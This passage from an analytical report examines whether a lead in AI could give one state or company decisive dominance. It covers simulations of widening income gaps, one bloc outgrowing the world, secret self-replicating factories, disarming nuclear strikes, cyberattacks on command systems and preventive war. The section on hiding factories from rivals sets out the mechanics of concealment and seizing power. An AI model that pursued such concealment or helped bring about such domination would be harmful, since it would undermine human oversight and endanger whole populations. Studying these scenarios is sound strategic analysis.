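| λz, catch-up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, catch-up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times |
| μ, income into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | None |
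| ρ, better technology into wider use | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ, effect of scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |

### When the gap closes and when it widens

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close after the head start fades as long as two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

Wider use improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and the product β·ρ is its strength. If the loop is stronger than the forces that help the follower catch up, it can widen the gap even when λx is negative and technology steadily leaks to the follower.

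If hardware is scarce, it limits how many AIs the leader can run, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. With fast investment, the conditions for closing the gap become

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

When the loop runs through investment, the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AIs, learns from them and earns more again. Slow investment delays the widening of the gap between the leader and its rivals, but if hardware is plentiful, it doesn't affect whether the gap widens. The conditions are more complicated when hardware is scarce.

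One of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios shows the difference. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, λx·λz is 0.0225, which is less than β·ρ at 0.08, so the gap widens. With scarce hardware, the left-hand side is 0.015, which exceeds β·μ at 0.01, so the gap closes. If the leader invests more heavily and μ rises to 0.07, the left-hand side falls to 0.012 and β·μ rises to 0.014, so the gap widens despite the scarcity.

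Scarce hardware can protect a leader, an effect Sytsma calls a hardware moat. A follower may be able to copy the leader's AI, but it lacks the hardware to run enough copies to compete, and it has less income to buy more. In an extreme case where the leader has 100 times the follower's income and invests a tenth of it in hardware, the follower would need to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

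But scarce hardware usually slows the leader in this model. Across Sytsma's ranges, the two sets of conditions imply that the gap closes in about 5% of cases if hardware is always plentiful and about 20% if it is always scarce. Scarcity can be called a "moat" in the cases where investment overcomes the shortage, but the leader would generally pull ahead faster if hardware were plentiful.

The model also leaves out most of the construction delay. A rise in the leader's income adds to its hardware straight away, although a new data centre would take at least 15 months. Building times affect only λh, the rate at which the follower catches up. As a result, the moat probably forms too quickly in the model.

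### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years, drawing each parameter at random from its range. A gap of 100 to 1 served as the mark of extreme dominance. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100 to 1 | Gap reaches 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
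| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes the 100-fold gap more likely but hardly affects how often the gap closes.

Sytsma counts the middle group of outcomes as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening, but after 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A follower in that position has plenty of time to respond, and the feedback may change during those 20 years.

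Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100 to 1, 96% had a positive λx, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the others reached that ratio through the hardware loop, and only two through the flywheel alone. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average. Sytsma's general-audience summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that a few took only three years and that the median without self-improvement was about 14.5 years.

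Ten years is much longer than the software races described earlier. A government that expected dominance to come through the economy would normally have years of warning in which to copy technology, find allies or build its own hardware.

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

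| Policy, begun at a 5-fold gap | 100-fold gap averted when λx is positive | 100-fold gap averted when λx is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to stop a self-improving leader, it delayed the 100-fold gap by 1.3 years on average. Starting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of these cases. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength, and warns that a follower who waits for proof may act too late.

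A follower could use denial only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as materials or machines for making chips. Sytsma doesn't model retaliation or war, so a government can't use the results to judge whether denial would be worthwhile.

### How far the results follow from the assumptions

In Sytsma's simulation, the range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of draws are positive, and the gap can never close when λx is positive. The scarce-hardware conditions hold in slightly more than half of the remaining draws. Convergence should therefore occur in about 20% of all draws, which is what Sytsma found. That 20% reflects the chosen ranges and provides very little evidence about how likely convergence is.

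The 96% depends on the same choice. About 78% of runs with a positive λx reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If we gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance, about 13% of runs would reach a 100-fold gap instead of 51%, and λx would be positive in about 61% of those instead of 96%. The difference between 78% and 5% is more informative. At least in this model, an early lead rarely becomes extreme without self-improvement.

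The upper end of the range for λx also has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software. He assumes that automation makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. The leader's technology gap then grows by 0.53 a year in logarithms, or about 70%. But the model multiplies λx by the logarithm of the gap, so its growth rate matches this calculation only when the gap is about 2.7 to 1. Beyond that point, the gap grows faster in the model than the calculation supports.

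It is also unclear whether λx could stay positive for as long as the model needs. Davidson and Houlden's lowest estimate of how much software could still improve was a million-fold. Software would improve that much in ten years at the recent pace, and much sooner in an explosion. If it stopped improving there, the follower could catch up in software before the average self-improving run reached a 100-fold income gap, although the leader might keep the factories it had built in the meantime.

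Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might copy faster when it is further behind, in which case the gap could become very large but would stop growing. The values of β, ρ and τ are speculative, as is the productivity of an AGI worker, which ranges from 1 to 16 times a person's. Using wide ranges avoids false precision, but the share of runs with a given outcome isn't a probability unless each value in a range is equally likely.

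The small effect of denial on self-improving leaders is also partly assumed. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, and positive values of λx go up to 0.50, so about seven in eight of them stay positive. Cutting off most of a leader's chips might have a much larger effect. The 92.8% figure for the other group comes from only about 80 runs.

The distinction between the two kinds of lead still holds despite these objections. A lead that feeds on itself grows faster and is harder to stop than one that comes from investment and deployment, which is slow to build and gives a rival many points at which to interfere. But a government can't use the simulations to determine which kind it faces.

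### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson considers a more extreme possibility, in which the leading country grows to make up nearly the whole world economy without attacking anyone. This doesn't happen today because economies grow roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. The American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio stays the same if both grow at the same rate.

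With AGI and capable robots, a country could use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. Davidson argues that growth would then become faster than exponential and that a bigger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

To illustrate the argument, Davidson gives each economy the growth path

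Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. This is the p = 2 case from *How a head start in self-improvement can widen*, applied to a whole economy. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and don't trade with each other:

| Larger bloc's output, relative to its start | Smaller bloc's output, relative to its start | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
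| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 98% |

The larger bloc ends up with almost everything, but only after its output has grown a hundredfold, which would take nearly seven years if output doubled every year.

Davidson considers several objections, including that countries trade, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading partners, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

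Davidson thinks a leader in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Chips depend on machines and skills from several countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to recreate them. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. If the leader had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards, and it might recover soon because it would be growing so fast. It could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

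This reply works better for the leader as a whole than for its chip industry. The only supplier of an essential machine can demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and sell to the follower instead. The delay matters most in the chip industry, which the leader's AI depends on.

Davidson finds the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Diffusion helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. Chips, phones and robots are especially hard to protect from copying because a buyer can take them apart.

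AGI might even increase this kind of diffusion. Suppose American companies have the best AI, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. The companies could make a lot of money by having their AIs direct German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

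A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doesn't think this risk would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can hold the country together.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have resources its rivals could never match. Without such a claim, its rivals would eventually catch up once the leader's technology stopped improving. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

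Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This might happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson remains unsure whether the spread of technology would prevent the leading country from outgrowing the rest.

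The objections about trade and diffusion reinforce each other. The easiest way to control more than half of world output is to form a bloc, but members that don't share the technology give their partners a reason to leave. If physical capital doubles once a year, the bloc would also have to keep its secrets for several years, but followers in AI have recently been less than a year behind. The argument is much stronger if growth becomes so fast that a few months of secrecy are enough.

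### Herd's hidden factories

Outgrowing the world would be visible to everyone, while Herd's self-replicating factories would grow in secret, underground or far from Earth. They would have to grow a long way from a small start, though they wouldn't need to outproduce the world.

Davidson estimates how long a single company would need to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. A company starting with $1 trillion would have to pass about $400 trillion, which would take nine months if its capital doubled every month. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after AGI. At the estimated rate of one doubling per year, it would take about nine years. In a later note, Davidson says the relevant AI is the one that exists after a software explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

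Suppose a hidden project must grow its factories a thousandfold and rivals have a 5% chance of discovering them each month. Both figures are invented.

| Factories double every | Time to grow a thousandfold | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 years | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 21% |
| Month | 10 months | 60% |
| 9 days | 3 months | 86% |

The factories would have to double about every nine days to finish within a three-month lead. Assuming a constant risk of discovery also understates the operator's risk, because half of the growth comes in the last doubling, when there is most to find.

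Large factories are physically hard to hide. The 93 AI sites in the IEA's outlook would average more than 500 megawatts each. A hidden site of that size would need a grid connection or its own power station, and it would have to shed nearly all the electricity it used as heat. Its builders would also have to join queues for turbines and transformers that other customers are watching. A rival with its own AGI could search satellite images and purchase records far more thoroughly than today's intelligence agencies can.

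To copy itself fully, a factory would also have to make its own chips, which no country can currently do alone. The AGI would need to fit the whole supply chain underground, invent a simpler one, or rely on chips bought beforehand. A stockpile could run many robots, but it would limit how far the factories could grow and how much more intelligent the AGI could become.

Factories in space would run on sunlight and be harder to find later. But rivals can see rocket launches, and the equipment would have to travel to its destination and work there without repairs or deliveries from Earth. An operator with a three-month lead could easily lose that lead during the journey.

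None of this rules out Herd's scenario. An AGI might invent very small machines that replicate in days, and today's construction times would then be a poor guide. Obedient AIs would also replace many of the people who might reveal the project. But the scenario needs a breakthrough in manufacturing as well as in software, and the operator has to achieve both before a rival does the same or notices.

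An operator could avoid much of this trouble by building its robot factories openly, as part of an ordinary industrial boom, and hiding only the plan to convert them to weapons. Rivals could count the factories but would have to guess whether the operator meant to convert them.

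## Whether a lead in AI can disarm a rival

A leader with far more factories, drones and money than its rival still faces the rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. America's thousands of extra warheads haven't persuaded the Kim regime to give up its own. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, also reject the argument that the United States needs nuclear superiority to compel other nuclear powers.

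*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue rivals in many ways, such as wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can overturn the nuclear balance and impose its will on rivals. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power requires a strategic monopoly.

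### What a disarming strike requires

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do at once: stop the rival from launching while the attack is on its way; destroy the rival's submarines; destroy its mobile launchers; destroy its silos; intercept any missiles that survive; and overcome the attacker's own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Warheads accurate enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions might help overcome that reluctance.

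The strike has to succeed almost completely, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival has five submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the road. If the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 35%. At 99.9% each, the chance is 90%.

Missile defence could make up for some failures. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Against 20 surviving missiles, two interceptors per missile would have about a 1% chance of stopping them all. Ten per missile would have a 99% chance if misses were independent, but they may not be, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all ten.

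*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make such a strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is what the attacker spends on the strike. If we ignore I, the strike is worthwhile only if the gain is at least as large as D when π is 50%, 11% of D when π is 90%, and 1% of D when π is 99%. The paper argues that this restraint disappears in a race for AGI, because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain and leave it unable to strike back.

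### Aschenbrenner's case

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear powers. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

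Superintelligence could produce a similar lead by speeding up military research. If billions of automated scientists and engineers fitted a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace. Robot factories would then build billions of drones, and thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find today's quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces on the ground.

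A three-month lead would be worth 20 years of military technology only if progress were 80 times as fast as before. Aschenbrenner gives another reason why a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking alone. He calls this plausible, but is much more confident about a lead of a couple of years.

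The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win battles quickly. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which could have done the coalition more harm than victory was worth. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, also points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and its later war in Iraq, but still failed to get the governments it wanted.

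### Fearon's countermeasures

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack, because a threatened state has many ways to keep some of its weapons usable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Here are some of the countermeasures they and Fearon suggest:

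| What the leader's AGI might do | What the rival could do |
|---|---|
| Find submarines in the open ocean | Keep them in protected home waters or large lakes, and play recorded submarine noise elsewhere |
| Find mobile launchers | Cover roads with netting, build decoys, move the launchers at night or under cloud |
| Intercept missiles | Launch more of them, with decoys and unpredictable paths, or deliver warheads by sea |
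| Break into command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |

Few of these require advanced AI. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon also thinks there are limits to what any intelligence can work out. If a general chooses the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the direction before the order goes out. Edward Geist of RAND, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, even with a quantum computer.

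The attacker also can't test the whole plan. It can't rehearse the destruction of every enemy submarine, and if it tried its malware on the real command network, the rival might think the war had begun. Suppose the attacker's simulations give a 99% chance of success, but there is an even chance that they leave something out and the true figure is 50%. The overall chance of success is then about 75%, and by the formula above, the gain needed to justify the strike rises from 1% to 34% of the damage from retaliation. Better simulations wouldn't help much if they relied on the same mistaken assumptions about the rival's secret systems.

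Fearon admits that some imagined powers would defeat these countermeasures, such as brainwashing a rival's leaders. He objects that if AGI can do anything physics allows, there is little left to discuss about policy. That is a fair objection to threats with no proposed mechanism, but it doesn't rule out unforeseen weapons.

Some historical evidence supports the other side. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, worked better than most analysts think. Winter-Levy agrees that for part of the Cold War the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But he says it was never good enough for a fully disarming strike. A state can therefore be slow to notice that its forces have become vulnerable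 and still have enough of them left to deter an attack.

Fearon's fellow contributors disagree about how much time states would have to adapt. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had years to learn to live with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller assumes that militaries and governments would need more than a few years to integrate AGI. Brundage's forecast covers work done on a computer, and he takes no position on robotics. His forecast therefore makes a sudden advantage in cyberattack more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the hardware for a disarming strike in weeks.

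### What it would cost to find and intercept everything

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has made a disarming strike infeasible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can't afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. But if the leader's AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the rival can no longer afford to build as many missiles as the leader can intercept.

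That example depends on a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold. That would only make the two prices equal, and the leader would still need several interceptors for each missile.

Even tenfold is a lot to ask of automated office work. Pimpale looked at the spending of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
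| Research and development | 28–48% |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% |
| Making and launching the products | 31–51% |

If AI did all the research, sales and administration at no cost, total costs would fall two- to threefold. For them to fall tenfold, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that drop may be possible. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Most of the rest pays for research and testing spread over very few units.

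Pimpale's plan includes satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground, and about 100,000 more in orbit. He estimates that the missile defences would take three to five years to build, and the whole breakout, from a sufficient lead in AI to the ability to strike, two to five years. He expects such a breakout to become possible in the mid-2030s.

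The strike would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when most of the rival's launchers are in their garrisons and most of its submarines are in port. But a fleet of 100,000 interceptors is almost impossible to hide. A rival that saw it going up could send its launchers onto the roads and its submarines out to sea, so the leader would probably lose the advantage of surprise by building the shield.

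Pimpale accepts that interceptors suit an open build-up better than a secret one, but expects the leader to win anyway because it can overcome each new countermeasure faster than the rival can invent another. His argument requires the AI lead to last for years. A rival only three months behind can have the same cheap design work three months later and use it to develop missiles and decoys.

Replacing the main nuclear forces is slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper still concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. In the meantime, a worried government could deploy netting and decoys and put its forces on higher alert.

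### Tyre's conditions and the attacker's choice of weapon

A leader might find a weapon that takes much less building. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asks when someone would have to stop others from developing AGI because no later defence could work. Tyre's answer has two parts, and both must hold for the weapon that conflict between advanced AIs settles on:

- Attacking with it is easier than defending against it, or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in material resources.
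- Someone can develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre compares intelligence with material by imagining two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 150 and the other of 100, that fight with fleets of drones. Material matters more if the weaker AI needs only a few extra drones to even the odds, and intelligence matters more if it would lose even with ten times as many. Cost matters because other countries can restrict a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are hard to make, and only nine countries have them.

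Tyre thinks both conditions will probably hold, because an attacker can pick the most favourable kind of attack while the defender has to be ready for all of them. If there are ten kinds of attack and each has an independent 10% chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Even if none does today, the next generation of AI may discover more kinds of attack.

One of Tyre's readers objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. German submarines seriously threatened Allied shipping in the First World War, but winning at sea would not necessarily have won Germany the war. Tyre was unsure what to make of this. One possible answer was that aggressors usually want to take a country rather than annihilate it, and that Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Another was that very one-sided conflicts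 end quickly or never start, so we mostly remember the balanced ones.

The point about annihilation doesn't help an operator who wants to rule the other country or use its industry. Tyre's argument about choice also works in the defender's favour when the defender has nuclear weapons, because the defender needs only one good way to retaliate. A new weapon that wins a war in one domain can therefore still fail to disarm the loser. If the defender has five independent ways to retaliate and the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping each, the attacker's chance of stopping all five is 59%.

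### Cyberattack

Tyre's second condition fits cyberweapons best. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares routes to dominance by what they need to start and how long they take. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer.

An attacker could prepare such a weapon without new factories, and the rival couldn't detect it by satellite. It is less clear whether the weapon would also meet Tyre's first condition, because Winter-Levy regards it as an open question whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace.

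Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can already find flaws in software and build sophisticated exploits. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over the systems that let a rival launch before incoming warheads land. But an attacker might use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay those systems, or to make their operators less sure that an attack is under way.

A nuclear command network is hard to attack. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear states to use different software, backup networks and AI defences of their own. An intruder would probably also need lasting access to the network, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might retaliate.

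A successful cyberattack might disable the rival's systems only briefly. Fearon argues that the leader would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government before the systems came back. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible use of a cyberattack is to delay the rival's response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

Even losing contact with the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were gone. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes proposals for new systems of this kind, which would make retaliation more certain but take a decision about nuclear war away from people.

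Cyber operations also make both sides less sure of their own strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. But the attacker would have the same worry about its own weapons. Fearon suggests that this uncertainty could slightly favor peace if both sides were about equally exposed.

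### How long a lead would have to last

A leader can disarm its rival only if its new weapon is ready before the rival's countermeasure. Suppose the leader takes *a* months to build the weapon, and the rival starts on a countermeasure *s* months after the leader starts and takes *c* months to finish it. The leader then has *s* + *c* − *a* months to disarm the rival, if that number is positive.

If the rival needs equally good AI to design the countermeasure, s is at least as long as the leader's time lead. If it doesn't, s depends on how long the leader can keep the weapon secret. The table assumes that s is three months:

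| Weapon | Countermeasure | Months to build weapon (a) | Months to build countermeasure (c) | Leader's opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding and repairing the flaws | 1 | 1 | 3 months |
| Submarine detection and interceptors | Decoys, dispersal and higher alert | 36–60 | 6 | None |
| Submarine detection and interceptors | A new class of submarine | 36–60 | 132 | 75–99 months |

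The 36 to 60 months are Pimpale's estimate for missile defences, and the 132 months are the construction time of the first Columbia-class submarine. The other times are invented. The rival would use the quickest countermeasure that worked, so the last row matters only if decoys, dispersal and higher alert fail.

If defences take three to five years to build and the rival can counter them in six months, the leader would need a head start of at least 30 to 54 months. It would also need interceptors much cheaper than the rival's missiles, which probably means cutting the cost of interceptors more than tenfold, and would have to keep that advantage throughout the build-up. The AI followers discussed earlier have recently been less than a year behind.

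Faster construction would change this more than a modestly longer lead would. If robots could build the whole system in three months, a three-month head start against the same countermeasure would give the leader six months to act. Nobody can estimate the lead needed for a completely unknown weapon, but the leader would still have to build it and rely on it without a full test.

A lead of a few months is most dangerous if the leader can use forces it already has. It could use a cyberattack to delay the rival's response while its missiles hit silos, garrisons and ports. Its AI would have to find flaws that the rival's AI had missed in several separate systems, and the leader would have to strike before the rival repaired them. The leader would also have to find every one of the rival's submarines at sea with the sensors it already had, because it would have no time to build new ones. The lead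 in AI might need to last only a few weeks, but it would have to be large enough for the leader's AI to solve a search problem that navies have worked on for decades.

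## Why a growing lead can give rivals a reason to strike

A leader might need years to become able to disarm its rival. In the meantime, the two could make a deal in which the follower leaves the leader's data centres alone and the leader promises not to abuse its strength later. But the follower may have no way to hold the leader to that promise.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Say they dispute something worth 100, have equal chances of winning, and would each lose 10 in a war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each side more than 40. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) develops two main explanations for why such governments might still fight.

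One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is private information. Governments know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they often have good reason to bluff or keep quiet. Fearon points out that explaining how you would win a war can make you less likely to win it. The leading state might want to win concessions by proving that its AGI can break into the follower's command network, but the proof would also show the follower which flaws to repair.

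Another cause of war is the commitment problem, which can lead to fighting even if both sides know everything about each other. The side that is growing stronger would like to promise restraint, and the declining side would like to accept. But no authority can enforce a promise between states, and the stronger side will be able to demand more later. The declining side may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning. According to Fearon, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, so it may attack even if it never expects its rival to. If A's lead in AI is growing, B could bomb A's data centres even if it is sure that A will never attack, because A could still dictate terms on trade, territory and B's own use of AI.

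*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems are the greater danger. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes how either side might try to stop a rival that was ahead. The United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to keep China from building superintelligence first, and China or Russia might respond in the same way to an American project.

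Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. War lets each side lock in an expected share of everything to come, but it destroys part of it. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by keeping the peace. If both care a lot about the future and war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d):

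| Share that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 33% | More than 50 points |
| 50% | No fall is large enough |

If the two sides start out equal, the follower has only 50 points to lose, so a war that destroys more than a third of what is at stake is not worth starting, however fast the leader is growing.

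The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If war destroys 10% of what the rivals are fighting over, and the follower's chance of winning drops by 45 percentage points before the two can bargain again, the follower attacks. If the same drop happens over ten rounds of bargaining, the follower loses only 4.5 points each round, and the leader can offer it enough each time to prevent an attack. An economic lead that takes ten years to become extreme is therefore less likely to cause a war than a software explosion that takes a few months, even if both produce the same final lead.

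### A worked example

In a simple model, the future has two periods. The early period, before the leader's AI takes off, is worth 1, and everything after it is worth 9. A war now decides who gets both. The follower wins with probability 0.5 if it fights now and 0.05 if it fights later, and war reduces its payoff by c. To keep the peace, the leader can let the follower have the whole early period. Later, the leader will concede only what the follower could win by fighting then.

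War now is worth 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c, to the follower, where c is the damage it suffers from fighting. If it waits, it gets 1 in the early period and then almost nothing, because fighting later would bring it only 0.05 × 9 − c, or 0.45 − c. Unless c is below 0.45, the follower would not carry out a threat to fight later, so the leader can ignore it. Waiting is therefore worth 1, and the follower strikes now only if c is below 4.

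Suppose each side loses 1 by going to war, so that fighting now leaves each with 4. Both would do better if the follower got 1 now and 3.5 later, for a total of 4.5, and the leader kept 5.5. But the follower can't make the leader hand over the 3.5 when the time comes.

This result holds even if the leader bargains generously. The leader could expect 0.95 × 9 − 1, or 7.55, from fighting in the later period, so it would never accept less. That leaves at most 1.45 for the follower. On the best possible terms, waiting would bring the follower 2.45 in total, while war now brings it 4.

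So far the follower has been certain that the leader will pull away. Suppose instead that this happens only with probability q, and that c is still 1. If the leader doesn't pull away, the follower still has an even chance of winning later, so the leader has to concede 0.5 × 9 − 1, or 3.5. Waiting is then worth 1 + 3.5(1 − q), or 4.5 − 3.5q, to the follower. A strike is worth 4, so striking is better only when q is above 1/7. At q = 0.2, for example, the follower might attack even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader will never pull away.

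With a higher cost of war, it has to be surer:

| Cost of war to the follower (c) | Chance of the leader pulling away that makes a strike pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 14% |
| 2 | Above 20% |
| 3 | Above 33% |
| 3.5 | Above 50% |
| 4 | None |

The cost of striking, c, includes the risk that the leader retaliates with nuclear weapons. Suppose the follower loses 1 from a limited attack and would lose another 50 in a nuclear war. If the attack has a 5% chance of escalating to nuclear war, c is 3.5, and the follower strikes only if it thinks the leader will probably pull away. At a 10% chance, c is 6 and the follower never strikes. The leader's nuclear forces therefore help protect its data centres while it is still building its lead.

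### How long a victory lasts and what a leader can concede

A war fought now probably wouldn't settle everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Bombing a data centre doesn't erase what the leader's researchers know, and copies of their model may survive elsewhere.

Suppose the follower's victory would last into the later period only with probability z, and otherwise the leader would recover and take everything. War now would be worth 0.5(1 + 9z) − c to the follower. With c at 1, the follower gains by striking only if z is above 1/3. Destroying chip plants, which take years to rebuild, might meet that condition when destroying a few data centres would not.

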